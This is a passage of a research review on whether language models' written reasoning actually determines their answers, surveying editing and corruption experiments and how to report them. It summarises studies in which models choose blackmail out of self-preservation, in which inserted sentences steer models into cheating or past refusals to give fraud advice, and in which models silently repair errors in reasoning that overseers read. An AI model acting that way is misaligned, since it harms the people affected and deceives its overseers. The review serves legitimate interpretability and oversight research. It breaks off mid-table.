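We also scored only one rival, 8. This doesn't change which answer wins, because either 7 or 8 has more than half of the probability in every row, but it can overstate the margin when 7 wins. In the question-only row, 7 and 8 together have a probability of about 0.75. If the remaining 0.25 all belonged to another answer, such as 12, the true margin would be about 1.0 instead of 2.64.

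The number of edits needed also depends on what we do with the text after an edit. If we change "12" to "13", delete the rest and let the model continue, the model may itself write "Removing 5 leaves 8". The answer would then flip after one edit of ours instead of two. But the model may return to 12 and answer 7. Jia and Mu (2026) ran this kind of test in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They changed a number or an operation in one step, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Only 3.9 percent of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, so a model like that would probably still answer 7 here.

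The same rows also show how many changes are needed to repair an explanation that doesn't support its answer. Suppose the explanation had originally contained the 13 and the 8, but its answer was 7. Changing the 8 back to 7 gives a margin of 1.90, and changing the 13 back to 12 instead gives 0.42. Either change alone gives 7 the higher score, so the repair takes one change, whereas flipping the answer in the other direction took two. The repair takes fewer because the margin starts much closer to zero, at −1.60 instead of 3.40.

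### An answer that doesn't need its explanation

In the question-only row, we have deleted all 12 words of the explanation, and 7 is still the scorer's most likely answer, with a probability of 0.70. The largest possible deletion is therefore a keep edit, even though changing just two words of the explanation flips the answer.

These results are compatible because deleting text only removes support for 7, while changing the numbers adds support for 8. The 12 words raise the margin by only 0.76, from 2.64 to 3.40, but changing two of them lowers it by 5.00. Similarly, the answer line adds 0.60 to the margin when it agrees with the calculation, but changing its last word lowers the margin by 6.14.

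Easy questions are likely to produce this pattern. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested answered 96 percent of the easier school science questions correctly both with and without a chain of thought. On algebra word problems, its accuracy was 28 percent without one and 43 percent with one. If the pens problem were harder, the question-only margin might well be negative, and deleting the explanation would then flip the answer.

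Our explanation could fail one existing faithfulness test and pass another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. If three dots have the same effect on our scorer as an empty explanation, our explanation fails this test. It would pass the editing test that Dhaini and colleagues used, because changing the 12 and the 7 changes the answer to 8. Reporting both measurements is more informative because they show that this scorer can reach the answer without the explanation but responds strongly when the explanation contradicts the answer.

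### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat the measurement, or compare it with another one, needs at least this information:

| Item | For the pens problem |
|---|---|
| Scorer | The model that wrote the explanation, with its exact version and numerical precision |
| Template | The full prompt, the answer prompt "Final answer:" and the candidates 7 and 8 with end markers |
| Edit rules | Replace numbers with whole numbers from 0 to 20, and keep the later text fixed |
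| Cost | 1 of 16 words with the answer line, 2 of 12 without it |
| Search effort | 1 edit scored with the answer line, 3 without it |
| Controls | Question-only margin of 2.64, and a flip threshold of −0.69 |
| No flip found | None, since we found a flip in both versions |

The scorer and template need more detail than a model name. The settings table in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is a useful example. It lists three models and their sources, the numerical precision, how the models chose each token and the maximum output length. It also records that an edited step could differ from the original by at most two tokens, and that a filter removed edits that were too improbable as text. The report should also give the cut-off for any such filter, since a strict one might reject "3 rows of 4 pens make 13 pens".

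Replacing the answer line with a seemingly neutral sentence can change the result. Garcia took correct solutions, left the reasoning intact, and replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, then got 41 percent of the answers right, and in 58 of 100 cases it reversed the sign of the number. When the replacement was "The calculation above gives the result.", it got 90 percent right. In the pens example, we put nothing in place of the answer line, and a report should include that detail.

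Every flip cost should be reported with the question-only control. For experiments that corrupt reasoning, Garcia also recommends recording where the explanation states the answer and testing the beginning, middle and end separately. If we had edited only the last word of the pens explanation, we would not have learned how the scorer responds to changes in the multiplication.

Readers can use the number of edits we scored to judge how seriously to take the upper bound. Publishing the edited texts also lets others check whether the texts follow the rules and score them on other models.

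For a set of problems, we should report the share of answers that flipped separately from the size of the edits. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the important evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller, but fewer of them changed the prediction. If we reported only the average edit size, this prompt would look like an improvement.

We should separately record answers that didn't flip, along with the largest number of edited words we tried. Suppose we test 100 explanations with edits of up to 8 words, and 60 answers flip. We can't calculate an average for all 100 of the fewest edited words found to flip each answer, but we can report the median because more than half of the answers flipped. If 45 had flipped, we could say only that the median was above 8 words for this search.

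The report should also count the problems we left out before the search began. Jia and Mu kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps (7,691 of the original 11,390), so their results don't cover explanations of wrong answers, which an overseer may care about most. When we measure how much editing it takes to flip an answer, we should count separately the explanations for which the scorer already preferred another answer before any edit. Including their zeros in the median would make the other answers look easier to flip.

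## What editing experiments have found

Almost all experiments on edited reasoning choose the edit in advance and measure its effect on the answer, instead of searching for the smallest edit that flips it. Each allowed edit that flips an answer still gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest such edit, and each one that leaves the answer unchanged is a keep edit.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

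Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to act as an assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 explanations, which averaged four sentences. The same model then did the scoring.

Besides replacing explanations with dots, they made three kinds of edit:

- They cut the explanation short after each sentence and forced an answer.
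- They had a second model write a mistaken version of one sentence, and the first model then rewrote everything after it.
- They had a model reword the beginning without seeing the question, and the first model again wrote the rest.

For the first two kinds, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the edit, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the edits never changed the answer. The table gives these areas and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from having an explanation rather than none.

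| Questions | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The same model relied heavily on its explanations for algebra problems and hardly at all for easy science questions. This reliance had little to do with whether the explanations improved accuracy. On LogiQA, they barely improved it, but editing them changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA.

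Adding a mistake had a larger effect than cutting on all eight tasks. This fits the pens example, where deleting the whole explanation left the answer unchanged but changing two words did not. The two columns aren't fully comparable, though. The curve for cutting includes the complete explanation, where the answer matches by definition, and a model that rewrites the rest of its reasoning may change its answer even without an added mistake.

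When a mistake changed the answer, replacing one sentence was enough to flip it, if we let the model rewrite what follows and don't count that rewriting as part of the edit. When the answer stayed the same, a different mistake in the same place might have flipped it. Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80 percent of the replacement sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the failures may come from sentences that weren't wrong. The results for keep edits are clearer. On the three sets of science questions, where the explanation rarely changed the answer, deleting the whole explanation, the largest deletion possible, usually left the answer the same.

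When Lanham and colleagues reworded the beginning of each explanation, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a reworded version would have stated it too. Since rewording changes many words, the result suggests that large edits that keep the answer are common, even on tasks where a single mistake often flips it. It doesn't prove this, because they compared accuracy and not individual answers. If rewording made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy wouldn't change.

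### Model size

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the simplest edit, deleting the whole explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models again depended less on their explanations, and every model depended less on its explanation when the problem was easier. They concluded that more capable models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

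A weak model may pick option A for most questions with or without an explanation, which makes its answers appear not to depend on its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) later repeated the comparison on other model families and corrected for this kind of bias. According to Xin's *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), small models looked much less unfaithful after the correction, and the corrected measure tracked accuracy so closely (R² = 0.74) that it may largely measure ability.

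Xin's own experiment found the opposite of the 2023 pattern. In the task, a model tracks four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the full arrangement after each one. Xin took the start of a solution, replaced its last arrangement with a wrong but possible one, and had 25 open-weight models continue from there. A model counted as following the edit if its later steps and answer were correct for the wrong arrangement. Following the edit always flips the answer, because the same swaps can't turn two different arrangements into the same one.

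The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the edit 16 to 18 percent of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97 to 100 percent of the time. Even on problems where a 0.6-billion model had tracked the boxes correctly up to the edit, it followed the edit only 39 to 44 percent of the time, so an inability to track boxes probably doesn't explain all of its failures. The models returned to the correct arrangement in at most 6 percent of cases.

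The two results are compatible because the larger models in the 2023 experiments could often answer without the text. In Xin's task, every capable model working without written steps was at chance, 1 in 24, once a problem had four or more swaps. Xin also cites experiments by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) in which 13 models received mathematical reasoning containing errors, and the larger models lost much less accuracy. Presumably a larger model can recompute a wrong sum from the question, but to recompute the boxes' positions it would have to redo every swap.

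For a task like Xin's, changing one written step is usually enough to flip a large model's answer. We can't extend this finding to tasks where the model can reach the answer another way, and the study didn't test whether an edit smaller than a changed arrangement would also flip the answer.

### Difficulty of the task

Jia and Mu extended the GSM8K experiment described earlier to harder questions, using the same model, Gemma-2-9B. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose from 3.9 percent on GSM8K to 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the share ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for a set of questions on global facts.

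But their edits differed between tasks. On GSM8K they changed numbers and operations, while on the other two tasks they changed the argument, for instance by asserting a wrong option with great confidence, which the stricter rules on allowed edits would forbid. To separate the effect of the task from that of the type of edit, they ran the missing combinations. Changes to the argument led to wrong answers in 6.5 percent of cases on GSM8K, while changes to numbers did so in 64.5 percent of cases on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. From this they attribute 98.8 percent of the explained variation to the task and 0.8 percent to the type of edit.

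That probably understates how much the result depends on the kind of edit. On the same multistep arithmetic, changes to the argument led to wrong answers at most 24.2 percent of the time, well under half the rate for changed numbers. Testing only changes to the argument would have made these answers seem much harder to flip.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, followed fewer errors overall and varied less from task to task.

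Jia and Mu also tried to determine whether a model recovers by silently ignoring the changed step or by openly correcting it. The result depended on the instructions given to the model that judged the texts. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of the same continuations judged to be silent recoveries ranged from 4 to 89 percent. The instructions had no effect on whether the answer was wrong, which is a good reason to base an editing measurement on the answer.

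### Starting the model on a wrong argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) supplies the start of a model's reasoning, whereas the studies above change a step of a solution. It uses 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task, including code, mathematics, law and reviewing scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues put this argument at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested, let the model continue to an answer, and compared the result with a run in which it reasoned from scratch.

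They tested 12 open reasoning models. Proprietary models often check that nobody has altered their reasoning, which rules out this kind of insertion.

The reasoning counts as faithful if it meets both parts of a definition:

1. **Stance consistency.** In both runs, the reasoning, any explanation shown to the user and the final answer all support the same answer. If a later part supports a different one, it has to identify what was wrong with the earlier part.
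2. **Causal influence.** The inserted argument changes either the answer that the model's own reasoning supports or the final answer.

Han and colleagues count only the cases where the inserted argument disagrees with what the model concluded by itself, 73 percent of the total.

Suppose a model normally answers that Venn is higher than Tolby, and we start its reasoning with "Venn's 340 is in feet, so Venn lies at only 104 metres." It could continue in three ways:

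| The model continues | Consistent? | Influenced? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So Tolby is higher." Answer: Tolby | yes | yes | faithful |
| "So Venn is higher." Answer: Venn | no | no | unfaithful |
| "But the figure is in metres, so Venn is higher." Answer: Venn | yes | no | unfaithful |

The last result is hard to accept, because the model found the error, explained it and answered accordingly. Its final answer was the same as its original one, so the formula counts this as no influence. A model that is good at catching errors can therefore get a low score.

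By this definition, 49.7 percent of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest faithfulness score, at 73 percent. Magistral-Small had the lowest, at 26 percent, just below gpt-oss-120b at 27.5 percent. Scores averaged 70 percent for legal questions, 28 percent for mathematics and 24 percent for code. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, as in the second row of the example. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics and code a model has to repair an error to finish the problem, and often does so without mentioning it.

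They also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. Reinforcement learning, applied after training on worked examples, reduced the score from 60 to 46 percent for MiMo-7B and from 61 to 51 percent for Olmo-3-7B. This is likely because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and the right format but not agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The evidence is limited, however, to two families of small models.

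Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. After Han and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). Xin found a correlation of 0.99 between how accurately a model tracked the boxes and how often it followed an edit. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Xin compared models on a single task, so that correlation reflects only the differences between models that Han and colleagues removed. The measures also differ, since following a wrong argument makes the answer wrong.

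*RFEval* provides little evidence about how much an explanation must be edited to flip an answer, because the model's own explanation is absent from the run with the insertion and so is never edited. A changed answer shows at most that a complete argument for a different answer can lead the model to that answer. The score also isn't a flip rate, because it counts a change in the reasoning as influence even if the answer stays the same.

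### How far the margin falls

An edit that doesn't flip an answer may still bring it close to flipping. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures this with Normalized Logit Difference Decay, or NLDD. In terms of the answer margin, with c as the original reasoning and c′ as the corrupted version,

NLDD = 100 × [margin(c) − margin(c′)] / |margin(c)|

Here the margin compares the correct answer with the most probable other token in the whole vocabulary. For answers of several tokens, it uses only the first. Dividing by the original margin makes different models comparable. The paper's definition also divides each margin by a constant S, the average spread of a model's logits (its raw scores for the next token), for the same purpose, but S is the same for every text that one model reads, so it cancels out.

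When the original margin is positive, an NLDD of 0 means that the corruption had no effect, and a negative value means that it increased the correct answer's margin. A value of 100 means that the corruption reduced the margin to zero, and a value above 100 means that it flipped the answer. In the pens problem without its answer line, changing "12" to "13" lowers the margin from 3.40 to 1.90, an NLDD of 44. Changing both numbers lowers it to −1.60, an NLDD of 147.

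The experiment used three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems from each of three benchmarks:

- **Dyck-n**, where the model keeps track of nested brackets
- **PrOntoQA**, which asks for conclusions from invented rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus"
- **GSM8K**, the grade-school mathematics problems.

Each reasoning chain had up to five corrupted versions. In each version one step was wrong ("15 × 2 = 32", or "No wumpus is a zumpus"), and all later steps were missing. The corrupted text had to pass two filters. Its length could differ from the original's by at most two tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, could be at most 1.5 times the original's for GSM8K and 3.5 times for the other datasets. The first filter limits only length, so a step with every word changed could pass. The second uses the model under test, so different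 models may have been tested on different edits.

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

On the bracket problems, the average NLDD was below 13 for every model. The strangest result was Gemma's on PrOntoQA. It answered 99 percent of the questions correctly, yet became more confident when its reasoning was corrupted and cut off. The paper calls this "anti-faithful" and interprets the reasoning as a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. Deleting the later steps may also have contributed to the rise in confidence, since the experiment never corrupts a step without also deleting the steps after it.

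We can't tell from these averages how many answers flipped. An average NLDD of 96.7 could mean that every edit scored 96.7 and no answers flipped, or that half scored 150, half scored 43.4, and half of the answers flipped. For each explanation, the experiment recorded a small edit and the margin after it, which is everything needed for an upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that flips the answer, but the individual margins can't be recovered from an average.

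Results for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K also depend heavily on whether the model may keep writing after a step is changed. In Jia and Mu's experiment, it could keep writing, and it rarely reached a wrong answer. When it had to answer immediately, it lost 61.5 percent of its margin on average. The model can apparently redo most of the steps that an immediate answer depends on.

### Where in the chain corruption matters

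The same paper defines a reasoning horizon as the step, excluding the first, at which corruption has the largest average effect. It puts the horizon 70 to 85 percent of the way through a chain and suggests that later steps contribute little or do harm.

| Benchmark | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

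The individual results are less regular than that, ranging from 63 to 100 percent, with only three of the nine between 70 and 85. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the largest effect came at the last step, so there were no later steps where the effect could decline. The decline was clearest on GSM8K, where corruption near the end had almost no effect.

Even there, the position is hard to interpret. As the paper acknowledges, a small effect at one step could mean that the model doesn't use the step, or that the intact earlier steps were already enough. A large effect late in the chain could mean that the corrupted step stated the result. This horizon therefore doesn't justify skipping the final steps when searching for small edits that flip the answer.

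### Steps that don't affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with the problem of earlier steps being enough by testing each step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with errors in them. They treat each sentence as a step and corrupt it by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers. If it has no numbers, they delete it. After the step they append "The final result is" and read off the probability of a, the answer the model gives after its full reasoning. With s for the original step and s′ for the corrupted one,

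necessity = p(a | earlier steps, s) − p(a | earlier steps, s′)

sufficiency = p(a | corrupted earlier steps, s) − p(a | corrupted earlier steps, s′)

score = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

Suppose a model solves a problem and then checks the result by another method. If the solution is intact, corrupting the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94. If the solution contains errors, corrupting the check might lower it from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26. If we had corrupted only the check, as most experiments do, we would have concluded that the model ignores it.

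Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score near zero decorative and steps with a substantial effect true thinking. They tested eleven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these shares of the steps scored 0.005 or less:

| Model | Decorative steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% |

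Few steps had a large effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4 percent of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent scored above 0.7. High-scoring and decorative steps alternate within a solution. Some decorative steps are passages where the model appears to check its own work. In an online account of an earlier version of the study, Zhao and colleagues reported that 12 percent of these self-checking steps scored below 0.005 for the same distilled model, and 21 percent for a small Nemotron model.

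The score probably labels too many steps as decorative, for two reasons. The first is that it can underrate early steps. The model has to answer right after the step, so after the opening sentence of a long solution it may give the final answer a probability of 0.001, whichever number that sentence contains. The sentence then scores close to zero, even if the whole solution builds on it. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps have higher scores on average, and this effect could be part of the reason.

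The other reason is that probabilities change very little near 1. If an edit lowers the answer's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 and a single rival answer takes up the rest, the score changes by only 0.0009, while the margin between the two answers' log-probabilities falls from 9.2 to 6.9. Several "decorative" steps could therefore together bring an answer much closer to flipping.

To test the scores, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps and asked Nemotron3-Super for the answer again. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps reduced it quickly. So for many of these problems, removing half of the reasoning is roughly an edit that keeps the answer. The low-scoring steps may still have helped the model write the remaining ones, which contain what it worked out from them, perhaps including the answer itself.

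They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened solutions. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 percent while its reasoning shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper's text reports a 66 percent reduction.

This method also doesn't measure how much an explanation must be edited to flip the answer. It tries one random change per step, and the effect of changing an unimportant number by 2 is weak evidence of what a well-chosen change of the same size would do.

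### What the studies have in common

The studies differ in so many ways that their percentages can't go into one ranking.

| Study | Edit | Text after the edit | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | cut, or one mistaken sentence | removed, or rewritten | whether the answer changes |
| Xin | one wrong arrangement | rewritten | whether the answer follows the edit |
| Jia and Mu | one wrong step | rewritten | whether the answer is wrong |
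| Han and colleagues | a wrong argument at the start | rewritten | consistency and influence |
| *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | one wrong step | removed | fall in the margin |
| Zhao and colleagues | numbers changed by up to 3 | removed | change in probability |

In all these experiments, the same model's answer can depend heavily on its written reasoning on one task and not at all on another. In those of Lanham, Xin and Jia and Mu, the dependence is strongest where the model would struggle to find the answer without the reasoning. We should therefore expect flipping an answer to take more editing on easy questions than on hard ones, at least if the model may continue writing after the edit.

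Mathematics seems to be an exception, since editing has large effects in some of these studies and small ones in others. Most of the disagreement disappears when we separate the studies by whether the model can continue writing after the edit. If it can, it usually repairs errors in easy mathematics, but the same errors sharply lower its margin if it has to answer at once. Datta and colleagues observed that forced answers are also somewhat unstable even without edits.

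Model size has no consistent effect on how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Larger models relied on it less in the 2023 experiments but more in Xin's experiments. Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models, though the pattern did not hold at every size. In *RFEval*, the score rose from 42 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 73 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version, but fell from 32 percent for the smaller gpt-oss model to 27.5 percent for the larger one.

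None of these studies weights its edits by size, so a changed digit and a rewritten argument each count as one intervention. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing edits only with others of the same strength. Measuring how much editing it takes to flip an answer also requires a search for the smallest edit that does so. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to attempt this search, but on inputs rather than reasoning.

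The nearest thing to such a search on reasoning is a method in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) for correcting reasoning that breaks an instruction, for example by being in English when the user asked for Chinese. The method finds the first violation and replaces a token there. If the model's next token is still the one it wrote originally, the method extends the replacement one token at a time until the next token changes. The model then continues by itself until the next violation. To look for flips instead, we could force an answer after each extension and stop when the margin becomes negative. This would give an upper bound on the cost of a flip from each starting place in the explanation, and the lowest of these would be an upper bound on the overall flip cost.

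## When the result comes from the edit and not the reasoning

A flip cost should reflect the content of the explanation, but an edit can also change things we didn't mean to test. The new sentence may be in a style the scorer never uses, or it may contradict an answer that appears two lines later. If the scorer responds to these problems instead of the content, the flip cost can come out too low or too high.

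### Stated answers

In the pens example, changing one word of the answer line flipped the answer. Garcia tested how much answer lines distort experiments that corrupt part of a chain of thought and measure the loss of accuracy. He divided solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and made the steps in one third wrong, for instance by replacing plus with minus or adding one to the numbers. Corrupting the first or middle third had no real effect on the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, but corrupting the last third lowered it from 97 to 21 percent.

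Most of this effect seems to come from the answer line rather than the final steps of the reasoning. The last third contained both, and the corruption turned the number in the answer line into a wrong answer. When Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76. The middle third now had the largest effect, at 6 points. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on competition mathematics, where the loss shrank from 63 points to 3.

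Garcia then tested the answer line directly by keeping every step of a solution correct and changing only the answer line to a wrong number. A model that works from the steps should still give the right answer.

| Model | Gave the wrong stated answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
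| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The larger models followed the wrong line much less often. With the plain wrong ending, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version and 1 percent for the 32-billion version. The 100 percent row for Qwen 2.5-7B isn't comparable with these figures because it comes from a test with a stronger wrong ending, so the wording of the line matters too. Even the 14-billion model lost 17 points of accuracy when Garcia corrupted the last third with the answer line in place, but it lost only 2 points without the line.

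The position of the stated answer also matters. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2 percent of the time.

If an explanation includes a line stating the answer, we can underestimate how much editing a flip takes when we may edit that line, and overestimate it when we must leave the line in place. Garcia also tested the second case and found that Qwen 2.5-3B still gave the right answer 95 percent of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was correct. Signs of these problems would be that the smallest edits that flip the answer are in the same place and of the same size across many different problems, or that edits to the reasoning steps barely change the margin.

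Garcia's protocol for studies that corrupt reasoning has three parts: a question-only control, a record of where the explanations state the answer, and separate tests of the beginning, middle and end. The model must be significantly more accurate with the explanation than with the question alone. If the explanations share an answer line, Garcia recommends removing it and repeating the tests at each position to see whether the most sensitive position changes. When we measure how much an explanation must be edited to flip the answer, we can run the search separately in each third, with and without the answer line.

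Some models solve fewer problems when the answer line is removed. Qwen 2.5-7B solved 197 of 300 problems with the line in place, but only 76 of those when a neutral sentence replaced it. On these 76, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and by 11 without it, so the main result holds. But a study that keeps only such problems loses more than half of its sample, and the problems it keeps are probably those where the answer is easiest to read from the steps. The last calculation may also still contain the answer, as in the pens problem.

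Garcia presents one of his comparisons as a re-analysis of the protocol of Lanham and colleagues, but they let the model rewrite everything after a mistake, and that would have replaced the old answer line too. The problem is most serious in experiments that keep the later text fixed, as searches for the smallest edit that flips the answer usually do. Garcia let his models write their answers freely, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that forced decoding may encourage even more copying.

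A model that copies the answer line may still have needed the reasoning to produce that line. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own solutions and asked for an answer. At that point, the model gave the right answer for fewer than 4 percent of the problems it went on to solve.

### Text the scorer would not have written

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not. They compared the two kinds of edit in invented scenarios where a reasoning model can blackmail someone or act as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences that might discourage either action, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

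The off-policy sentences came from three sources: the experimenters, other models, and the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy sentences, Macar and colleagues used resampling:

1. Cut the reasoning at the chosen point.
2. Have the model write the next sentence many times.
3. Use an embedding model to select sentences with the intended meaning.
4. Insert a selected sentence and let the model continue to a decision.

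Off-policy sentences from all three sources barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

Macar and colleagues also compared the text just before and just after each insertion, and found that the immediate effects of resampled and off-policy sentences were far more similar. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan changed after 67 percent of the resampled sentences and 62 to 65 percent of the off-policy ones. In the whistleblowing scenario, it changed after 87 percent and 71 to 79 percent. The models therefore usually reacted to an off-policy sentence at first, and much of its effect must have disappeared later in the reasoning. Forcing an answer straight after an edit leaves no later reasoning, so off-policy text may be less of a problem there, though the experiment doesn't test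 this.

Some of the difference may also come from how specific the sentences are. A resampled sentence can refer to the people and events in the scenario, while a handwritten expression of doubt may fit any situation. Macar and colleagues note that the off-policy sentences often seemed out of place.

If a scorer ignores text it didn't generate, a search will reject small edits that would have flipped the answer had they been written in the scorer's style. The search will then overestimate how much editing is needed to flip the answer, and count too many edits as keeping it. One sign of this is a continuation that drops or contradicts the new sentence without giving a reason. Another is that an edit flips the answer only after being rewritten in the scorer's style with the same content.

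Resampling avoids this problem, but we lose control over the size of the edit because the model chooses the words. If we resample "Venn lies at 340 metres" and look for a lower height, we may get a long sentence about how uncertain the figure is. We can measure its distance from the original afterwards, but we can't count on getting a one-word change. Exact changes can also be rare. If the model writes "140" at that point once in 5,000 attempts, we need 5,000 samples on average to get that edit.

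A compromise is to make the small edit ourselves and use the scorer's probabilities to measure how unlikely it is. If the scorer gave "340" a probability of 0.9 at that point and "140" a probability of 0.0001, the difference in log-probability is about 9.1. We can set several limits on this difference and report the flip cost under each one. A stricter limit can only raise the flip cost or leave it unchanged. But a strict limit also excludes the edits we may care about most, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one fact gives every alternative a very low probability.

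### Removed content that comes back

Resampling also showed that deleting a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can repeat the idea a few sentences later when it rewrites the rest of the reasoning. Macar and colleagues measure this with resilience, the number of times they have to intervene before the content stops reappearing.

In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed the final decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. All types of sentence had seemed about equally important when looking only at the first replacement.

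An answer can survive a deletion because the model restored what we deleted. We can check the continuation for the deleted content and delete it again until it doesn't return. This takes many more samples and can bias the result, because runs in which an important idea never reappears may be unusual in other ways.

### When inserted text does steer a model

Other experiments tested inserted sentences on five types of behaviour, including blackmail and cheating on programming tests. In most of them, adding a prepared sentence at random places in the reasoning changed the behaviour more than resampling, which had almost no effect.

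The setups differ in at least three ways, which together could explain the opposite results. The first is that the prepared sentence could appear many times, about once in every tenth of the reasoning, so even if the model's reasoning overcame one copy, another soon followed. In one run where the experimenters replaced the model's refusals, the model still declined to give advice on insurance fraud after one replacement but gave it after two.

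The content also differed. Some of the prepared sentences stated the desired conclusion, such as that the model would help with the request, whereas Macar and colleagues mostly inserted considerations against an action. A stated conclusion acts much like an answer line, so strict rules on allowed edits would exclude it.

Finally, the experimenters resampled differently from Macar and colleagues. They regenerated the text until certain words, such as "leverage", no longer appeared, but a model that is already planning blackmail can easily describe the same plan without that word. Macar and colleagues selected new sentences that expressed a particular meaning, which is a much stronger intervention.

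Foreign text doesn't always have a weak effect on the answer. When we measure how much editing it takes to flip an answer, we should count every inserted copy as part of the edit and report single and repeated insertions separately.

### Edits that the scorer recognises

A model may also be able to tell that someone has changed its text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured this with simple questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then started the model's reply with reasoning that favoured the other option, stopped mid-sentence and let the model continue.

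They recorded two outcomes:

- **Detection:** in a follow-up question, the model says that the earlier text was not its own.
- **Resistance:** the model's final choice doesn't follow the inserted reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6 percent. This is the average of two rates, the share of altered texts it flagged and the share of unaltered texts it accepted, so guessing would give 50 percent. It never flagged an unaltered text, which means that it flagged about 35 percent of the altered ones. It resisted 48.6 percent of them. The two outcomes often occurred separately, as these approximate shares show:

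| | Flagged the text | Didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
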